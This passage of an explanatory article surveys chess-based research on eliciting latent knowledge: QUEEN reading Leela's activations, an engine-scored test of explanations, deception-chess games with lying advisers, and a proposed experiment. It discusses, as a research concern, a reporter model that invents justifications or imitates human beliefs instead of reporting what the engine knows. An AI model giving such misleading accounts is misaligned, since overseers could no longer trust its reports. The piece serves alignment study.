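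Leela's activations matter to the result. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that received the position as a written list of pieces instead of the activations. After the first examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a sound first move in only 9.7% of puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version that read Leela. A version that read Leela but was not trained on the questions found one in 1.3%. The questions therefore taught the language model to read the engine, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build AZELK.

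Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and invents a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's policy 53.8% of the time. This is fair evidence against simple copying, but where the moves differ, QUEEN's justification cannot explain Leela's choice. The published tests cannot show whether the justification reflects something Leela represents or reasons QUEEN learned in its own later training.

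### Scoring an explanation with an engine

Commentary and QUEEN's explanations both lack a good measure of whether they are true. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on a reader's opinion. A language model must write its explanation as a short program that checks any position for a feature, such as a passed pawn for White, and outputs true or false. The program should output true in positions where the better of two moves kept its advantage, and false in positions that followed the weaker move.

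Press and Golubev add a third group, in which the player starts with the better move but loses the advantage later. These boards look much like the successful ones, so they expose superficial explanations. In one example, the statement "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in the third, where the player had lost the advantage. An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, each with eight positions the model had not seen.

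Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly for explanations. They averaged between 17% and 30% with BinProp, a method that first builds a collection of motifs and tests them on 200,000 positions. These figures are hard to interpret because a program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, since the lowest of three accuracies would usually be three or four out of eight. Real motifs can score below that because the boards within a group are similar, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about all eight and scores zero. BinProp does improve the results, but even 30% doesn't show that the explanations are reliable.

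Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time.

The method could help score AZELK's answers because it turns a vague claim into something an engine can test, but it would not show that the answers came from the engine. Press and Golubev say they measure how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. A motif can be true and useful even if Stockfish never computes it.

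### Advice from stronger players

Volunteers have tested the human side of the problem with informal games of *deception chess*. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, and gets advice from several stronger players, some of whom are honest and some of whom try to make the player lose. The player always has access to good moves, but must work out whose advice to follow.

*Deception Chess* describes a game against Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com, in which the player had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Somebody else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately. In a second game, a newcomer to chess played a weaker version of Komodo with the same mix of advisers.

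The setup resembles the debates that Christiano would allow in AZELK, since the advisers can argue about a move and the weak player judges. Chess makes the task hard because one bad move can lose the game. Suppose the player picks the honest adviser's move 90% of the time and any other suggestion is a serious mistake. The chance of getting through 30 moves without a serious mistake is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A win would therefore be impressive, but a loss would be weak evidence of how well the player judged most of the arguments.

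A handful of games cannot give a reliable success rate. A series of separate puzzles, which a reader suggested and the organiser planned to try, would allow more trials and make it clearer which arguments had misled the player. The games also model a different danger from that of a human simulator. The deceptive advisers know the truth and want the player to lose, whereas a human simulator can result, without any such aim, simply from training on people's answers.

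### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a run of the test that Christiano described. Burns and colleagues used weak labels but asked only for moves, while Bhaskar and colleagues asked questions about the board but used perfect answers. Nobody has trained a reporter on a strong engine using amateurs' answers, then scored it on questions the amateurs got wrong.

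QUEEN would be a practical starting point. Researchers could keep its frozen Leela network, its connections and its first stage of simple questions, then add questions that call for judgement, such as whether a sacrifice works or an attack will succeed. Amateurs would supply the answers, and a stronger engine's verdicts would be used only in the final test. SmolLM3 was trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may predict what people believe better than a network trained only by self-play, which would make imitation of human answers a more realistic danger.

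The experiment should include a second copy that reads the position as a list of pieces. If both copies beat the amateurs by the same amount, the improvement probably comes from averaging out the amateurs' random mistakes. If only the copy connected to Leela answers correctly where most amateurs make the same mistake, it is probably using knowledge from the engine.
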